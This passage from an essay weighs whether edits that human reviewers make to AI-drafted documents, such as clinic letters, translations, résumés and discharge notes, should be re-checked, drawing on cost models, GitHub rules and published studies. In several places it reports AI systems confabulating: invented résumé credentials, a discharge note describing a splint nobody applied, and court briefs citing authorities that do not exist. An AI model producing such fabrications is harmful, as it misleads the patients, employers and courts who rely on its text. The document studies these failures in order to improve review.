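Many people would object that checking every version wastes time. A doctor who has already explained that she felt the swollen knee herself shouldn't have to explain it again after fixing a comma.

GitHub has had to answer the same complaint. An approved pull request can become outdated when colleagues change the main code it started from. GitHub revised its approval rules to cancel an approval when that starting point, the merge base, changes after the review, but the approval survives in most cases where the shift brings in no new changes. The same revision closed a loophole that had let people assemble the final merge on their own computers and slip in unreviewed changes. On branches protected by these rules, GitHub now accepts a merge made this way only if its contents exactly match the version that GitHub's own system generates. Both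 rules depend on whether the content differs from what the reviewer approved, not on whether somebody has touched the file.

A clinic's system could do the same by storing a hash for each sentence. If the doctor has dismissed a warning about the swollen knee, and neither that sentence nor the source has changed, the system needn't show her the warning again. It would flag "10 mg" because that sentence is new. It could also ignore changes that cannot affect the meaning, such as a double space, but someone has to choose those exceptions carefully, because removing one punctuation mark turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg".

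The system should check the whole letter after the last edit but, to avoid distracting the doctor, show her only the warnings she hasn't already answered. An edit to one sentence can make another wrong, as when a doctor changes "right knee" to "left knee" in the first line but leaves "right knee" in the referral at the end. The referral sentence's hash hasn't changed, so a system that checked only changed sentences would pass it. Projects on GitHub face the same problem when two changes work separately but fail together. The strict form of GitHub's test rule therefore requires a pull request to be up to date with the main code before anyone merges it.

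## The case for checking only some edits

Advocates of selective checking think the system should treat an edit that could harm Mr Hall, such as changing "5 mg" to "10 mg", differently from one that almost certainly could not, such as changing "see him again" to "review him". Their reason is that every re-check is a burden, and most of it falls on the doctor.

### When a re-check is worth its cost

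A simple rule compares what a re-check saves with what it costs. For a given edit, let

- p be the chance that the edit added an error
- d be the chance that the check finds such an error
- L be the loss if the error goes out
- c be the cost of running the check
- a be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the check warns about a correct edit
- r be the cost of dealing with a false alarm.

The re-check is worth running when

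p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·r

The left side is the expected saving, because the check prevents a loss only if there is an error and the check finds it. The right side is the expected cost. The clinic pays c for every check, and if the edit was fine, which has probability 1 − p, the check raises a false alarm at rate a. If the check were perfect (d = 1 and a = 0), the rule would simplify to p > c/L, a comparison that factories have long used to decide whether to inspect incoming parts.

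All the values in this table are invented. The $5 for a false alarm is about two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour.

| | "5 mg" to "10 mg" | "see him again" to "review him" |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| d | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L | $500 | $20 |
| c | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| r | $5 | $5 |
| Expected saving, p·d·L | $24.00 | $0.02 |
| Expected cost, c + (1 − p)·a·r | $0.57 | $0.60 |
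| Re-check? | Yes | No |

The dose edit passes the test so easily that large errors in the guesses wouldn't matter. Solving the rule for p gives the break-even point:

p = (c + a·r) / (d·L + a·r)

When an error would cause a $500 loss, re-checking is worth the money if at least about one such edit in 670 (0.15%) adds an error. For a $20 loss, the break-even rate is 3.6%. Selective checking therefore saves money mainly by skipping edits that could do little damage even if wrong.

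Only 10 of the 57 cents in the first column pay for running the program, and the rest is the expected cost of false alarms. A clinic could therefore run the check on every edit and use the rule only to decide which warnings to show.

The rule also treats d, the share of errors the doctor corrects, as fixed. If false alarms led her to ignore warnings and d fell from 80% to 20%, the expected saving on a dose edit would fall from $24 to $6. This risk is probably the best argument for checking only some edits.

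### Estimating the risk

An organisation with good records can estimate p by counting. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) does this for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where engineers must write a report after each incident and link the code changes responsible. It started from 377 of these reports and found that about 5% of the changes sent to production led to a reported incident. The figure excludes errors that nobody noticed or reported. A clinic would need incident reports that identify both the letter and the edit responsible.

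Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a model that scores each code change for its risk of causing an incident. By flagging 10% of changes, it can catch 60% of those that cause one. To see what that is worth, suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are harmful (Prime Video's rate, borrowed for illustration) and keep d = 0.8 and L = $500:

| Group | Changes | Harmful | p | Expected saving per check |
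|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 30% | $120 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | $8.89 |

If a colleague's review costs $50, it is worth paying for only in the flagged group. An automated check that costs about 60 cents, including false alarms, is worth running on both groups. The case for matching effort to risk is therefore much stronger for human review than for automated checks.

Meta's own system, RADAR, is consistent with this. It lets low-risk changes skip human review, but most of them must still pass fixed rules, a risk-score threshold and a review by a language model. The main exception is mechanical transformations that engineers have vetted once and that don't use a language model. The thresholds also depend on who made the change. Changes from approved AI routines with strong safety records qualify if they fall in the safest 50% by risk score, while an engineer's own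 change must by default fall in the safest 5%.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that these caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them a third as often. They say this is not a causal estimate, and it couldn't be, since RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. The figures suggest that the selection works, but they don't show that skipping an automated check would be safe.

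### Sorting edits by what they change

A clinic without a risk model could sort edits by type. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the schemes that researchers use. Many start by separating surface edits, such as spelling and formatting, from edits that change meaning, a distinction that goes back to studies of writing from around 1980. In a common version, the second group includes adding information, correcting facts and removing redundant text.

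These schemes classify an edit by the editor's intention. That works well for studying how people write, but it is a poor guide to risk, because an edit can have effects the editor didn't intend, as when Mr Hall's doctor accidentally doubled his dose.

A program could instead require a re-check whenever the changed words include a number, unit, name, date, "left", "right" or "not". The list should also include hedges such as "possible", since altered hedges were one reason no whole-paper rewrite passed the checks in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026). But no list is complete, since an edit can add a new clinical claim, such as "tolerates it well", without using any of these words.

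A language model could judge meaning better than a word list, but Lan and colleagues warn that such models bring problems of cost, reproducibility and consistency, and that automatic classifiers in general can struggle in unfamiliar subject areas. Also, if the system already sends every edit to a model to check whether it is harmless, then for little more money it could send the source as well and check whether the edit is correct.

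### Who says that an edit is harmless?

The reviewer could label her own edits. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for recording work that people and AI systems share. When a reviewer changes a draft and approves the result, the record contains a structured diff, her reason, some tags and a fingerprint of the original. A structured diff lists each change as an operation at a particular place. If a clinic stored its letters in named fields, the record for Mr Hall's letter might include:

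| Operation | Place | New value |
|---|---|---|
| replace | /complaint/side | left |
| replace | /medication/ramipril/dose | 10 mg |
| replace | /plan/follow_up | review him |

With this format, a system can select edits by location. It could re-check every edit under "/medication", however the doctor worded it. For ordinary prose, the location may be only a paragraph number.

CHAP also has an optional field, "intent_preserved", which is true if the reviewer kept the AI system's decision but expressed it better, and false if she substituted a different decision. Shahid and colleagues intend it for learning from corrections, because it helps show whether the system is making the wrong decisions or expressing the right ones badly. They call the field informational and do not propose using it to decide which edits need another check, although it looks well suited to that.

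Two of their own examples show why it isn't. In one, a law-firm partner raises a contract's liability cap from 12 months' fees to 24 and marks the field false, which is clearly right. In the other, a support worker edits a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The field is true for this edit, which makes one sentence warmer and adds another: "I have also requested a goodwill credit for your account."

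That may fairly describe the reply as a whole, since the decision about the damaged order could be the same. But the added sentence will lead the customer to expect the money, and it is false if nobody has requested the credit. A system that skipped re-checks whenever the field was true would release the sentence unchecked. Part of the problem is that one label covers all the changes, including both harmless rewordings and new promises.

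Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP cannot defend against a participant who lies or approves something without reading it. Honest mistakes are probably more common in a clinic. Mr Hall's doctor believes she has corrected a knee and tidied a sentence, so she would mark the field true in good faith. Reviewers are least able to label slips like hers correctly, even though these are the slips that most need a re-check.

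The two kinds of labelling error also have very different costs. With the invented values above, wrongly treating the dose edit as harmless loses a net saving of about $23.43, while wrongly treating "review him" as risky wastes about 58 cents. One missed dose edit costs about as much as 40 needless checks. A sensible system would let the reviewer's label add a re-check but never remove one, and would re-check any edit whose risk was unclear.

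A team that re-checks only some edits should also re-check a random sample of those it would normally skip. Otherwise nobody will find out whether those edits are as safe as the rule assumes. If a check that finds 80% of errors found five in 500 skipped edits, the true error rate would be about 1.3%. By the earlier break-even points, skipping such edits is reasonable if an error costs $20 but not if it costs $500.

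### One changed date and eight stale ones

The main objection to selective checking would remain even if every edit were labelled perfectly, because a correct edit can make another passage wrong, as with the referral that still says "right knee".

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) tests how well language models deal with this. In one example, a user plans a trip in conversation and the model records each date. The trip begins on 14 May, and the user dates the other events relative to that day or to another event. The user then asks to start on 17 May instead.

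| Event | What the user said | Recorded date | Correct date after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip begins | | 14 May | 17 May |
| Flight out | Two days after the start | 16 May | 19 May |
| Call the hotel | One day before check-in | 16 May | 19 May |
| Hotel check-in | Three days after the start | 17 May | 20 May |
| Dinner | Four days after the start | 18 May | 21 May |
| Food tour | Five days after the start | 19 May | 22 May |
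| Museum | Six days after the start | 20 May | 23 May |
| Hotel checkout | Seven days after the start | 21 May | 24 May |
| Flight home | Eight days after the start | 22 May | 25 May |

If someone changes only the first date, the other eight no longer match it, and the flight leaves the day before the trip begins. A re-check of the edited line alone would pass it, because the user asked for 17 May. Reading the whole plan wouldn't be enough either, since a traveller might have a museum ticket for a fixed day. Only the conversation shows that the dates depend on each other, so a re-check would have to read both the conversation and the whole plan.

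Kikuta built 150 cases of this kind from 50 scenarios, including invoices, project schedules and software settings. Each scenario had versions with 10, 50 and 100 items. A language model generated the conversations, and another drafted the correct answers. A human annotator reviewed the drafts and revised 23 of the cases. Six models then attempted the 120 cases reserved for testing, and an attempt counted as complete only if the final result matched the correct answer throughout.

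When the models were given both the conversation and the current document and answered in one pass, they completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the cases. For most of the methods tested, most errors were missed updates. Asking a model to review its own changes four times raised completion by 0.5% to 8.2%, while generating four answers and having the model choose the best raised it by 3.3% to 12.5%.

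Kikuta's results have limits because the test used models, not human reviewers, who might do better or worse. The conversations were synthetic, and each case had a definite answer, which real documents often lack. The best score came from GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, and Kikuta expects the test to become too easy. Even so, models whose task was to update every affected item sometimes missed some.

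Dependent passages are harder to find when they don't repeat the changed fact. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a research paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. Searching for "215" finds the number but misses "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items", which are now wrong too. Five AI editing systems handled repeated numbers almost perfectly, but the best corrected 70.5% of the indirect claims and the worst 14.8%. Such claims are common in at least one field. Kruthof used a language model to search 199 recent papers on language technology, and it found indirect claims in 37.2% of them.

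Kruthof also had the best model write a short plan before editing, and its score on the indirect claims fell from 70.5% to 55.5%. The score possibly fell because the plan left out some passages that needed changing, although the study doesn't establish this. If that is the reason, a re-check that first picks out passages to inspect could fail in the same way.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, in which a program maps the connections within a document before anyone edits it. The map records which passages cite each other, which ones need another passage to make sense, which sections contain which passages, and which passages discuss related subjects. When an edit arrives, the program follows these connections and gives the model only the linked passages, typically 10% to 15% of the text. Across six models, the average consistency score was 76% with this method,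 compared with 56% when the model received the entire document. That is a large improvement, but many inconsistencies remain. The map also covers only the document, so it would miss connections that exist only in a conversation, as in the trip.

Given this objection, p should be the chance that the edit made anything in the document wrong, and L should include the resulting losses. A re-check is worth skipping only if that chance is low. Advocates of selective checking can accept this by using the type of edit to decide whether to re-check, and then re-checking the whole text. This takes almost no extra work for a 48-word letter. For a long manual, a map of the connections between passages could narrow the search.

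Some harmful edits would still go unchecked because they look cosmetic. Suppose a letter about Mr Hall reads "He takes ramipril. He also takes aspirin. He should stop this before the operation." If the doctor swaps the first two sentences and moves "also", "this" refers to ramipril instead of aspirin. The letter then tells Mr Hall to stop the wrong drug, although she has changed no number, drug name or instruction.

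### Marking errors instead of rewriting them

Limiting what reviewers can change, as Takano's hiring study did, also reduces the need for re-checks. The strictest version lets reviewers mark errors but not correct them.

In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler compared marking errors with correcting them, looking for a cheaper way to collect training data for translation systems. Ten students, eight of them studying translation or interpreting, worked on German machine translations of English talks. Each student marked the errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose a method for each of a further 100.

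Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and led to many more changes. The students left 26.2% of sentences untouched when marking, but only 0.29%, or three sentences, when correcting. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the students had often rewritten translations that were already adequate. Each needless rewrite could add an error, although the researchers did not count how many did.

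Marking also had drawbacks. The students couldn't mark a missing word or show that words were in the wrong order. They also agreed less about what to mark than about what to correct (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting, where 1 is perfect agreement). When free to choose, they chose marking for 61.9% of the sentences, but 60% of the students said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

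A marked error also still needs to be corrected. If a model makes the correction, the reviewer can no longer introduce a new error while typing it, but the model can. Newer systems are designed to limit that risk too. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) instructs a translation model to correct only the errors flagged in an earlier step and leave everything else unchanged. The model may not follow the instruction, but a program can easily compare the two versions and reject any change outside the flagged words.

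*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) applies much the same reasoning as the cost rule to whether a system should edit a draft at all. Its system, which answers financial questions, uses trial runs to estimate how often each type of repair fixes an error and how often it damages a correct answer. The system edits the draft only when the expected gain is positive, and it may only add something missing or replace a specific passage.

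Limits of this kind suit a translation better than a clinic letter. Mr Hall's doctor could mark "right knee" as wrong, but if the letter left out a swelling that only she had felt, she would have nothing to mark. A clinic could let her edit most of the letter freely and restrict only the riskiest facts. If the dose came directly from the medication record, she could not mistype it in the letter. To change it, she would have to update the record, where the system could prompt her to confirm the new dose and the next doctor would see it.

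## How often a correction adds an error

Jones's 7% is a rate for software repairs. Researchers have measured edited prose much less often, and most compare only the whole text before and after review, which hides errors the reviewer introduced.

If an error in the AI output survives the reviewer's edits, the original check either missed it, and will probably miss it again, or raised a warning that the reviewer didn't act on. Errors that the reviewer introduced have never been checked. How much an organisation gains by running the same check twice therefore depends largely on how many errors its reviewers introduce.

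### French abstracts, passage by passage

The most direct measurement comes from Minder and colleagues, who sorted French translations under their five labels. They took 24 English abstracts on language technology, about 150 words each, that DeepL, Systran or eTranslation had translated into French. A language-technology expert corrected each translation, and so did someone from a group of translators, linguists and translation students. Both had instructions to make the text fit for a French-language journal. The annotators then recorded what happened to each passage that was wrong in the machine translation or that the reviewer had changed.

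| What happened to the passage | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then fixed | 255 | 194 |
| Wrong, changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Wrong, left alone | 68 | 131 |
| Right, acceptably changed | 99 | 49 |
| Right, made wrong | 33 | 26 |
| All labelled passages | 485 | 433 |
| Errors in the edited texts | 131 | 190 |

The experts made a right passage wrong in 33 of 485 cases (6.8%) and the translators in 26 of 433 (6.0%). These totals include wrong passages that nobody touched, so the percentages understate how often an edit makes a right passage wrong. Of the passages they changed, the experts turned 33 of 417 from right to wrong (7.9%) and the translators 26 of 302 (8.6%). The rates would be 15% and 20% if every passage that was changed but stayed wrong also contained a new error.

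Even the lower figures are close to Jones's 7% and well above the break-even rates in the earlier cost example (0.15% for a $500 error and 3.6% for a $20 error). Some edits to translations may still not be worth re-checking, because the annotators also counted clumsy phrasing, wrong prepositions and "neutral" errors, which were acceptable passages that could have been better. Many of these would cost far less than $20, so the expected loss can be small even when the error rate is high.

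Most of the errors left in the edited texts were there before the edit. Experts introduced 33 of the 131 errors left in their texts (25%) and translators introduced 26 of 190 (14%), all in passages that had been right. If all the passages that were changed but stayed wrong were also counted as introduced errors, the shares would rise to 48% and 31%.

The translators fixed only 194 of the 358 wrong passages (54%), while the experts fixed 255 of 353 (72%). Because the translators left more of the original errors in place, the errors they introduced were a smaller share of those remaining after review, which doesn't mean they were more careful. Both groups fixed between seven and eight errors for every right passage they spoiled. Review made both sets of translations much better, but it also added more than one error to the average abstract.

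Much of the risk came from changing text that was already correct. The experts changed 132 correct passages and added errors to a quarter of them, and the translators changed 75 and added errors to about a third. Most of these edits improved the style or at least did no harm, but they had no errors to remove. Reviewers can't just leave correct passages alone, because they don't know in advance which ones are correct.

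Omission was the third most common error in the experts' edited texts, although it was not among the ten most common for any of the three translation systems. The experts may have dropped content while rewriting sentences, but the ranking alone can't prove this, since fixing other errors would also push omissions up the list. If they did, a re-check that looks only for unsupported claims would miss an important kind of editing error, because a deletion adds no claim to test.

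The study is small. The translators' group had only four people, and all the critical errors in the edited texts came from a single text by one of them. Minder and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The counts are good evidence that competent reviewers regularly introduce errors, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

Some corrections introduce typos. In a small test of edited Slovak translations, *skLEP* (2025) found that most edits improved the text, but one made it worse because a native speaker had accidentally typed the same word twice. A spell checker can catch a repeated word, but it would not flag a wrong dose such as "10 mg".

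### Sixty résumés before and after review

Takano's hiring experiment used stricter review rules and produced a different kind of evidence. Takano paired each of ten invented résumés with two job advertisements and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite it three times for each job, which gave 60 drafts to review. Every résumé came with a list of the facts it contained and a list of plausible things it lacked, such as certificates and software skills. The instructions neither encouraged the model to invent details nor warned against it.

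Takano was the only reviewer and followed a written protocol that set the order of checking: numbers, credentials, qualifiers, tools and skills, the boundaries between professions, career gaps, and the job's requirements. Takano could restore facts but not add anything or improve the writing. Review sessions lasted no more than about two and a half hours, to limit tiredness.

An LLM judge from a different company then compared each version with the original résumé and listed the problems it found. The average fell from 6.88 problems per résumé before review to 2.82 afterwards, a drop of 59%, but 45 of the 60 corrected résumés (75%) still had at least one.

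| Type of finding | Before | After | Net removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item from the list of things the résumé lacked | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Existing claim altered | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Qualifier dropped, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| Other new claim without support | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |
| All findings | 413 | 169 | 59.1% |

The reviewer removed every invented name but reduced dropped qualifiers and other unsupported claims by a net 55%. An invented name is easy to notice when the original résumé had none, but noticing that "basic Python" has become "Python" requires a word-by-word comparison.

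Knowing exactly what to look for also helped. Each job advertisement deliberately included a requirement that the candidate did not meet. Before review, 47% of the drafts in which this could be measured implied that the candidate met it. After review, only one of 57 did. The protocol's last step was to go through the job's requirements, which probably explains much of the improvement.

How many errors did the review add? Counting whole résumés gives almost no answer:

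| | At least one finding after review | None after review |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finding before review | 44 | 14 |
| None before review | 1 | 1 |

Only two drafts were clean before review, and one of them had an error afterward. That is a rate of 50%, but with two cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The apparent new error may not be real, because the judge sometimes made mistakes (it was right about 18 of the 20 résumés in a validation sample). It could have missed an error in the draft and detected it only after the edit.

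The category counts are net, so they don't show any errors added to the other 58 drafts. A researcher could find them by going through the stored diffs.

The reviewer was likely to add few errors here because they had the facts at hand and were not allowed to polish sentences. The French reviewers spoiled many correct passages by polishing them. A recruiter trying to make a candidate sound impressive would have more opportunities to add a false claim. One of the 60 drafts went through unedited by mistake, so the experiment slightly understates how many errors a completed review removes.

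### A reviewer who knew less than the draft

An AI draft can contain facts that the reviewer can't confirm, even though the main argument for letting edits stand is that the reviewer knows more than the source contains. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote or corrected audio descriptions, the spoken narration of a video's visuals for blind viewers. One AI draft for a cooking video read "Golden fritters with chili sauce on a white plate." A participant rewrote it to say that the fritters could be served with ketchup.

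The video showed a red sauce but did not name it. The AI system identified it as chili sauce from the video's YouTube description, which the editing screen did not display. The participant, who could see only the sauce, replaced this supported detail with a guess.

Showing the reviewer everything the AI system used would prevent some errors of this kind. A re-check would also have to use the written description, because the video alone might not show whether the sauce is chili sauce or ketchup.

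Other additions were harder to classify. Participants working on a clip from the film *Tangled* described what a character was feeling, for example that she was "afraid that he may wake up at any moment". Traditional audio description guidelines discourage such interpretation, while some recent work suggests it can help blind audiences. A study that counted these additions as errors would report a higher error rate than one that did not, even if the edits were identical.

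### Two hospital studies

Errors in medical documents can harm patients, but the two most relevant hospital studies did not directly count the errors that corrections introduced.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared AI drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that covers what happened during the stay, with versions by the patients' own doctors. For each of 100 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) edited both versions without being told which was which. Residents had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, giving two ratings for each patient.

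Raters judged the edited AI summaries more complete than the doctors' summaries but slightly worse on confabulation, which covered both invented and erroneous statements. On a scale from −10 (doctor's version significantly better) to 10 (AI version significantly better), the average confabulation score was −0.98. Raters saw no difference in 129 of the 200 comparisons, favoured the doctor's version in 52 and favoured the AI version in 19. In 43 of the 52, they rated the doctor's version only slightly better.

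It is unclear from this result whether the additional errors came from the drafts or the edits, because nobody rated the unedited summaries for confabulation. There is some reason to suspect the drafts. The senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The system, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had to summarize summaries to fit long records into the models, and Small and colleagues say this often caused chronological errors. Residents also changed less of the AI text than of the doctors' text (31.5% against 44.8% on average), so if most errors had come from editing, the doctors' summaries should have fared worse.

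The study is therefore better evidence that hurried reviewers miss errors than that edits introduce them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the time limits may have inflated the number of errors. By comparison, O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI scribe's draft.

Emergency doctors in Seoul worked even faster. For *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six doctors write discharge notes for 50 past cases themselves, then edit AI drafts for the same cases an hour later. Their median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Three other doctors rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

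| Type of note | Average rating for correctness |
|---|---|
| Written by a doctor alone | 4.20 |
| AI draft before editing | 4.45 |
| AI draft after editing | 4.38 |

Across all ratings, raters judged the edited notes slightly less correct than the AI drafts. But each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times, each time next to a different doctor's version, and could have come to recognise them. When Song and colleagues kept only the first rating of each case, they found no significant difference between drafts and edited notes. The raters also agreed only modestly about correctness.

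Song and colleagues then audited the drafts. Only one of the 50 contained a confabulation, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. That error was already in the draft, and the published audit doesn't say whether the doctors added false statements of their own.

That omission matters because the six doctors removed this confabulation only five times in the 300 notes they edited. If they had added a false statement to six notes (2%), they would have added more false statements than they removed. They may still have improved the notes in other ways, and the raters did find the edited versions more concise. But when drafts are this accurate, even very careful reviewers can have trouble reducing the number of false statements.

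### When review stops reducing errors

A little algebra makes this precise. Suppose a text has N passages, of which E are wrong. The reviewer fixes a share f of the wrong passages and spoils a share s of the right ones. The number of errors after review is then

E′ = E − f·E + s·(N − E)

The second term is what the reviewer fixes, and the third is what the reviewer adds. Review reduces errors only if f·E is greater than s·(N − E). The two are equal when

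E = N·s / (f + s)

The break-even point is the number of errors at which a reviewer fixes as many as they add. Suppose a text has 100 passages, and the reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. The break-even point is then 100 × 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8 errors.

Suppose a reviewer checks a draft of 100 passages, corrects 60% of the errors, and introduces errors into 3% of the passages that were right. If the draft has 20 errors, the reviewer fixes 12 and adds 2.4 on average, leaving 10.4. If it has only four, the reviewer fixes 2.4 and adds about 2.9, leaving about 4.5. The second draft gets worse because it has few errors to fix and more correct passages where the reviewer can introduce new ones.

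The same formula shows what would happen if reviewers with these rates corrected the text repeatedly:

| Errors in the draft | After one round | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.4 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

Each round of review moves the number of errors 63% of the way to the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. The number settles at that point, and could reach zero only if reviewers never added errors.

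*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for language models that correct their own answers, but in terms of accuracy instead of errors. A model turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability CS, which corresponds to f, and keeps a right answer with probability CL, which corresponds to 1 − s. Accuracy then approaches CS / (1 − CL + CS), or f / (f + s), however accurate the first answers were.

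They tested the theory on eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured the two probabilities in a single round of correction and used them to predict the accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. The formula therefore works for at least one kind of corrector. But it depends on f and s staying the same from one round to the next, which is easier to arrange for a model that sees only its previous answer than for a person.

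The French abstracts give a rough idea of where the break-even point lies for human reviewers. Nobody counted the right passages that reviewers left alone, so N and s are unknown, but errors per abstract are enough for an estimate:

| Per abstract | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 14.7 | 14.9 |
| Share of them fixed | 72% | 54% |
| Right passages made wrong | 1.4 | 1.1 |
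| Approximate break-even point | 1.9 errors | 2.0 errors |

The last line divides the number of passages spoiled by the share of errors fixed. With nearly 15 errors per abstract, these drafts were far above the break-even point, so it's no surprise that review helped so much. A translation with only one error would be below it, and the same reviewers might make it worse. This assumes reviewers would spoil as many passages in a good draft as in a bad one, which is probably too pessimistic.

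As drafts improve, a larger share of the errors in released texts should also be ones that the expert added and no one has checked. An expert who fixes 72% of 15 errors and adds 1.4 leaves about 5.5 errors, a quarter of them new. The same expert working on a draft with two errors would leave about two, of which roughly 70% would be new. Better drafts would still leave fewer errors in total, but the growing share of unchecked ones is a reason to re-check edits.

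### Reviewers do not have constant rates

The formula treats f and s as fixed, but experiments with human reviewers show that they vary. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how results depend on the draft. Professional linguists corrected translations by people and by two systems from a 2023 competition, one middle-ranked and one top-ranked. Expert raters scored the errors by severity, so lower scores are better.

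| Who made the translation | English to German, before → after | Chinese to English, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-ranked system | 6.45 → 3.83 | 3.98 → 2.23 |
| Top-ranked system | 3.30 → 2.98 | 2.22 → 1.87 |
| Human translator | 3.79 → 3.53 | 2.05 → 1.91 |

As the formula predicts, review helped much less when the translation was already good. In German, it improved the middle-ranked system's score by 2.62 points but the top-ranked system's by only 0.32. Liu and colleagues also found that some passages got worse even when the average improved. All these systems are old, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to how much review would improve today's translations.

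The human translations fit the formula less well. A straight line through the two German machine results predicts that a translation starting at 3.79 would end at about 3.1, but it ended at 3.53. The editors changed only 35% of the human translator's passages, compared with 68% of the top-ranked system's, although the raters considered the system's translation better. Liu and colleagues suggest that people overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar. If so, f could fall as AI drafts come to read more like human ones.

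Another round of human review does not reliably improve the result further. When a second group of linguists corrected the human translations again, the Chinese-to-English score improved from 1.91 to 1.82, but the English-to-German score got slightly worse, from 3.53 to 3.70.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti et al., 2025), in which professional translators corrected machine translations into Italian and Dutch. According to human raters, the median change in quality was positive whether the draft was good or bad to begin with, and for most levels of starting quality it was close to the largest possible improvement. The break-even point may therefore be very low for skilled professionals. But a median doesn't show how many passages got worse. It would be positive even if reviewers had damaged a third of the passages and improved the rest.

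Sarti and colleagues also found that warnings change how people edit. In most versions of their task, the software highlighted words that might be wrong. Translators working into Italian edited 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them, while those working into Dutch edited 14% without highlights and about 10% with them. The highlights did help translators deal with more of the serious errors planted in the drafts. But where highlights lead to more editing, the reviewer has more chances to spoil something, so even the first run of a check can affect both f and s.

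The beginners who edited audio descriptions in the study by Do and colleagues also made fewer changes to better drafts. They averaged 5.6 text edits per video on drafts from a simple prompt, but 2.4 on better drafts from a system that followed professional guidelines. Fewer edits mean fewer chances to introduce an error, which should lower the break-even point for good drafts.

Poor drafts seem to have made people miss more. Both drafts for the cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the 16 participants who wrote a description from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the simple draft did. Those six had many other problems to fix, which may have taken up their attention. The groups are tiny, but the results fit the idea that editing a bad draft wears people out.

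Some errors are also much harder to see than others. The better draft for an origami video described a 45-degree turn of the paper when the video showed a turn of 90. Only one of 13 participants corrected it. An average value of f doesn't show such differences between errors. Suppose that no reviewer can see 4 of the 20 errors in the earlier example, while the other rates stay the same. Repeated review would then leave about 8.6 errors instead of 4.8, because those four would never be corrected.

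Reviewers may find it especially hard to see errors they have just introduced. If Mr Hall's doctor rereads her letter, she may well miss the "10 mg" she typed by mistake, because that is still the dose she has in mind. Her second reading therefore isn't the independent round of correction that the formula assumes. Comparing the letter with the medication record doesn't depend on what she was thinking.

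## Corrected documents that still contained fabrications

Error rates measure only how often reviewers go wrong. The best evidence of how they go wrong comes from a handful of public failures in which someone corrected or repeatedly edited a document and released it with false content still in it. Several of these failures came before a judge, so the people involved had to explain, sometimes under oath, who had changed what and who had checked it.

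These cases became known because the corrections failed, so they can't show how often corrections fail. Suppose lawyers correct 10,000 court filings a year. The public would hear about 100 failures if 1% of the corrections failed and every failure came to light, but also if 20% failed and only one failure in twenty came to light. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) points to a database of more than 1,000 American legal cases involving false AI output, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the corrections that worked. False citations are probably overrepresented too. An opposing lawyer has a motive to look them up and can quickly show that a case doesn't exist, whereas few people have a similar motive to look up Mr Hall's dose.

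### Fixing only what the judge had noticed

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, filed a ten-page brief about documents that State Farm wanted to withhold. Michael Wilner, a retired judge, was handling the dispute as special master for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). He concluded that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

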